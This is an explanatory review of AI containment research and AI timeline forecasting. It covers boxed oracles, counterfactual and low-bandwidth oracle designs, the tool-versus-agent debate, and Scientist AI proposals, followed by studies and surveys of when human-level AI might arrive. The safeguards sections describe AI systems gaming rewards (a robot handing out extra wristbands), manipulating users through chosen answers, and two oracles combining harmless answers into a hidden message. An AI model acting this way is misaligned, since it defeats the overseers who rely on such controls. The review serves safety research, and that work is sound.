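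*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later gave a more general treatment. In its example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and then works at the bar, where it earns rewards for serving people who wear them. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. To prevent this, the designers can make the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot still misjudges age by appearance one time in three, but it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands deliberately. This result assumes that the robot has a correct model of its world.

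### Moral status and the paper's conclusion

An oracle could also do harm without escaping or deceiving anyone. To predict what people will do, it might simulate them in so much detail that the simulations could suffer, and then delete them when it had its answer. The oracle itself might have moral status, in which case confining it and repeatedly resetting it could wrong it. The 2012 paper "Thinking Inside the Box" raises both possibilities but does not settle them, since that would require knowing which computations are conscious.

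They called their review of safeguards a "generally discouraging exercise" and judged the methods other than physical confinement "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous". They still recommended exploring oracles, arguing that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is a strictly simpler problem than making an unrestricted AI safe, and that confinement makes many of the other safeguards more effective. They concluded that superhuman AI might prove "potentially survivable".

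Containing one oracle does not stop other people from building an AI and leaving it uncontained. "Thinking Inside the Box" mentions the pressure of competition, but its conclusion is mostly about whether a project could control its own machine. One reply is that the first project to have an oracle could use a lead of perhaps six months to find a way of protecting everyone from later systems. The plan would depend on the project's intentions as well as its engineering, because the same lead might let the project take power.

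### Tools instead of oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this debate assumed the wrong kind of machine. In his long critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the nonprofit neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He explained the difference using Google Maps, in a passage that also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that is served by the driver following its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

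An agent and a tool can both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose to build the tool. On this view, *Thinking inside the box* was wrong to assume that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to outrace their rivals. Karnofsky replied that developers that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

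Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think about a question. Karnofsky found this vague. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) focused instead on the step where the tool explains its plan. A driver can see a route on a map, but if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that it will work. Designers might therefore require plans that users can understand. The tool would then have to model its users and choose what to tell them based on how it would affect their beliefs, which brings back the danger of manipulation.

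Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. The designers chose the wrong measure of success, so the tool causes harm even though it has no hostile intention and never acts on the world directly.

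Karnofsky also expected AI to develop mainly as tools, since most software could run that way. Yudkowsky pointed out that cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically and that trading programs place orders far too fast for anyone to approve them. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said the usual progression at work was to write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, to let it act with as little human input as possible. Both predictions were partly right, since chatbots that mainly answered questions came first and companies then gave the same models the means to act.

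### From containing an oracle to training one without goals

The 2017 paper on oracles proposed two designs for machines that might be arbitrarily intelligent and motivated to escape. The first, the counterfactual oracle, uses the same rare erasures as calculated indifference but also rewards good answers. Normally the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the actual outcome, and automatically rewards the oracle for accuracy. Because the oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers.

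The rule for scoring accuracy has to make an honest estimate the best strategy. One such rule penalises the square of the error. If a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8, an estimate of 6 has an average penalty of 4, and an estimate of 8 has one of 8. The best answer is the expected profit, assuming nobody sees the estimate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but not when they were public, because in the simulation a public prediction changed what investors and customers did. If a company would have made 6 without a public prediction and the oracle publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The oracle had correctly predicted the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen the prediction. The design also works only for questions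 whose answers an automatic system can mark. An oracle can't usefully predict whether a treatment works unless someone will test the treatment when the prediction is hidden.

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, such as yes and no. Its reward must depend on one question at a time, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Using two oracles creates a similar risk, which illustrates the weakness in checks and balances. Even if every five-bit message is safe, two oracles could combine theirs into a ten-bit message, and some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit messages may not be safe.

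Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has proposed building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" and compares it to the oracles of 2012 and 2017. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It could help scientists or check the actions that other AI systems propose. The design is meant to give it no preference about what its estimates lead to. But a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice, and reporting the results.

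*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its approach with earlier attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence. The paper proposes training the AI "within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Its training data would record most sentences as things that somebody said, so the AI would learn to explain human goals without adopting them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

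The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would repeatedly underestimate harm in a coordinated way. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The case for safety therefore depends on both numbers being small. The paper argues that they are, but does not measure them in a working system. It also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

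In 2025, Bengio and colleagues observed that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks, and they attributed this partly to commercial and military competition. By 2026, proposals for non-agentic AI also included agents. *AI Safety* (2026) places the Scientist AI inside a larger system where an agent might, for example, propose installing a software patch. The Scientist AI would then forecast the likely consequences, alongside independent verification and other controls. This could make a careful company's agents safer, but it would not restrain a competitor that chose not to use such a system.

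## The evidence on timelines: past predictions and a survey of experts

Neither of the 2012 philosophical papers predicts when the machines it discusses will exist. The urgency of their warnings depended partly on how soon human-level AI might arrive, which people had been trying to predict since the 1950s. Armstrong examined those earlier predictions with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, and Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for new ones.

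### Ninety-five predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) began with reasons to expect experts to predict AI badly. Psychologists had found that experts judge best when a task is repetitive, can be split into parts and, above all, soon shows them whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, make a prediction every day and see the result the next. Human-level AI would arrive only once, nobody knew how to build it, and most people who predicted a date would get no feedback for decades. People do expect such predictions to contain errors, but this was the only feature of the task that clearly helped.

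To assess experts' past predictions, the study used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including 95 timeline predictions, which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they named a year with a 50% chance, he used that. For a poll of several experts, he used the median answer. Some people had given a date only for a weaker machine or a superintelligent one. He left those dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to decide what phrases like "during this century" meant. In a talk also called *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) described the process as "somewhat subjective" and invited listeners to make their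 own estimates from the published data.

The predicted dates were scattered, and two predictions were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for poor predictions. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data gave this idea little support.

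The second explanation is that AI always seems to be about twenty years away, near enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. The predictions fit this explanation better than the first. Of the 62 that the study classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 that it classed as non-expert. The dates in the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. The study concluded that experts had shown no advantage over non-experts.

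The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were bound to include many short-range forecasts. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 22 years ahead.

### An error in the spreadsheet

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each predictor had reached a date, with options such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. It was attached to 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

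As a result, an AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI model, was classed as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups because the database included several predictions by each. Grace thought only about ten entries were obviously misclassified, with 30 more doubtful for other reasons, but this was enough to make the comparison unreliable.

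Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation and counted how many predictions in each group fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a slightly wider window than before.

| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, so the finding that experts predict like everyone else no longer holds. But the new figures do not show that experts predict better. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to become AGI researchers.

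Several results still hold because they did not depend on the faulty column. The predicted dates vary widely, the test of the Maes-Garreau law is unaffected, and 34 of the 95 predictions fall 16 to 25 years ahead, whoever made them. Armstrong also still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "everyone else".

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the original finding before Grace found the error. Its case studies do not depend on that finding, and they offer a different reason to be careful with credentials. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field, expected to achieve far more in a summer than they did, though their forecast would have seemed the most reliable one at the time. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, criticised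 its approach in the 1960s and was largely right about its limits. However, the authors chose these famous cases, so the cases cannot show how often outsiders predict better than insiders.

### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

The study's more lasting contribution may be its distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people spend long enough on it, such as making a video game, and managers can estimate how long it will take. Insight requires a new idea. Many predictors had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. Making computers faster takes grind, but Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that making a fast computer intelligent might still take an insight.

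Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a problem like this. Armstrong and Sotala said only that its age suggested a solution was probably not imminent. The arrival of AI seemed even harder to predict, because people did not know which insights it required, while the Riemann hypothesis was already stated exactly and lacked only a proof.

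Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis discovered while working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after comparing its conclusion with the standard statement of the hypothesis and running several independent checkers.

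The proof came in 2026, fourteen years after Armstrong asked an audience whether anyone could guess its date, and nothing known in 2012 pointed to that year. That fits the claim that insight is hard to predict. It also blurs the distinction, because if machines can find proofs, people can buy some insights with computing power. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the others solved none.

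Researchers had chosen those problems and stated them precisely. The paper notes that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Armstrong and Sotala saw the same difference between the Riemann hypothesis and AI.

They advised being much less certain about any date. When a listener at the talk asked whether this meant expecting AGI later, Armstrong said the uncertainty ran in both directions and gave a rough 80% range of 5 to 100 years. A range that wide is of little use for planning, but it allows for a crucial insight coming very soon or very late.

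### The survey of 2012 and 2013

To find out what experts believed, Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to answer a short online questionnaire: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in the two Oxford conferences of December 2012 (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field (TOP100). They received 170 replies from 549 invitations. They counted each reply once for every group the respondent belonged to, and a few people belonged to more than one, so slightly fewer than 170 people took part.

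The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they thought established ones like "AGI" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They later regretted not explaining "most". If a few occupations employ most workers, a machine might master most professions and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

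Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that no disaster interrupted science. They also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column below gives the sum of the average chances for the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Asked in | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Bad or extremely bad |
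|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| EETN | April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The dates are medians that leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people ticked it for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. Counting those 28 answers as later than any year would probably push the 90% median beyond 2075.

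Respondents also estimated how quickly a machine far better than any human in most professions would follow HLMI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to good or extremely good outcomes and an 18% chance to existential catastrophe. In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom apply the outcome figures to superintelligence, but the question mentioned only HLMI.

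### Whose opinion the survey measured

The most quoted figure, a 50% chance by 2040, depends heavily on who replied. Participants in the Oxford conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies (42%), and their median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Most of the Oxford group had come to a meeting about building general AI, and people who expect it soon have more reason to attend. They also knew the organisers, which helps explain why 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association.

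The groups also disagreed about research approaches and risk. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. On average, the AGI group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, and the most-cited authors put it at 8%.

Two earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom describe suggest that forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 81% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, the median estimate among 21 participants in an AGI conference was that machines would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, by 2040. The questions differed, but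 probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had declined to answer. Dreyfus had, telling them, "I wouldn’t think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check, they pressed 28 people from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups who had not replied. Three then answered, and their responses gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three replies are too few to be sure.

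Another version of the results, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, obscures the difference between the groups. Its table, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the most-cited authors' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075. These match the table's combined figures, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. The table also gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, although 43 was the number of replies and the rate was 49%. The survey paper's own dates for the most-cited authors, 2024, 2050 and 2070, are therefore more credible. Müller and Bostrom had put the raw data online, but the results page of PT-AI, the conference series behind the first group, now only refers readers to the paper. The version of the paper posted to a preprint server in August 2025 uses the same data, though its date can make it look like a new survey.

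### Does the first study undermine the survey?

Müller and Bostrom cited the 2014 paper on past predictions. They accepted that AI predictions are often inaccurate and tend to place AI about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. They answered that their survey aimed to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. Grace's correction removes the claim that experts do no better than laypeople, but it makes little difference to this answer because the experts in the survey still had no feedback on their long-range forecasts.

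Yet Müller and Bostrom also used the results as evidence. They argued that because experts thought superintelligence was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad, people should study its effects before it was too late. This argument gives the dates some weight as predictions. They also argued, more modestly, that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This second argument is safer, but it doesn't depend on the survey.

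### Later surveys and the test of events

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents were chosen because they had recently published at leading AI venues, not because they had attended conferences about AGI. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

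The 2047 date refers to a harder milestone than the 2050 date that the most-cited authors gave in 2013. The 2023 survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the older one asked only about typical human performance in most professions. Expectations had therefore moved earlier by more than the three years between the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, obscures this shift by attributing the older definition to the newer survey.

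The wording of the question greatly affected the forecasts. Other participants in the 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of all occupations, and gave it a 50% chance only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Even for HLMI, participants asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The choice of question could therefore change the result by more than the decade that separated the groups in 2012 and 2013.

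The newer survey offers some support for the older one on the dangers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Substantial concern therefore existed well beyond the audience of the Oxford conferences, even if that audience inflated the 2012 averages. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

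Forecasters now get some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. The 2023 respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, was one of the six exceptions. AI solved one about a year after a 2025 panel, described in the 2026 review, in which a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance of doing so by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%.

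The same panel underestimated AI's progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and that "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, had predicted even slower progress than the experts.

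Some forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. The same forecasters gave a median of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But they had chosen to take part, and many already expected HLMI soon and feared its consequences, so their median has the same weakness as the Oxford group's. Their accuracy on test scores a year ahead also does not prove that their 2030 forecast is right.

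By late 2026, AI had proved one of the hardest theorems in mathematics, but this alone does not meet the 2012 definition of HLMI, which covers professions from teaching to plumbing. The 2023 respondents also put wiring a house among the late milestones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the remaining professions could follow well before 2040.
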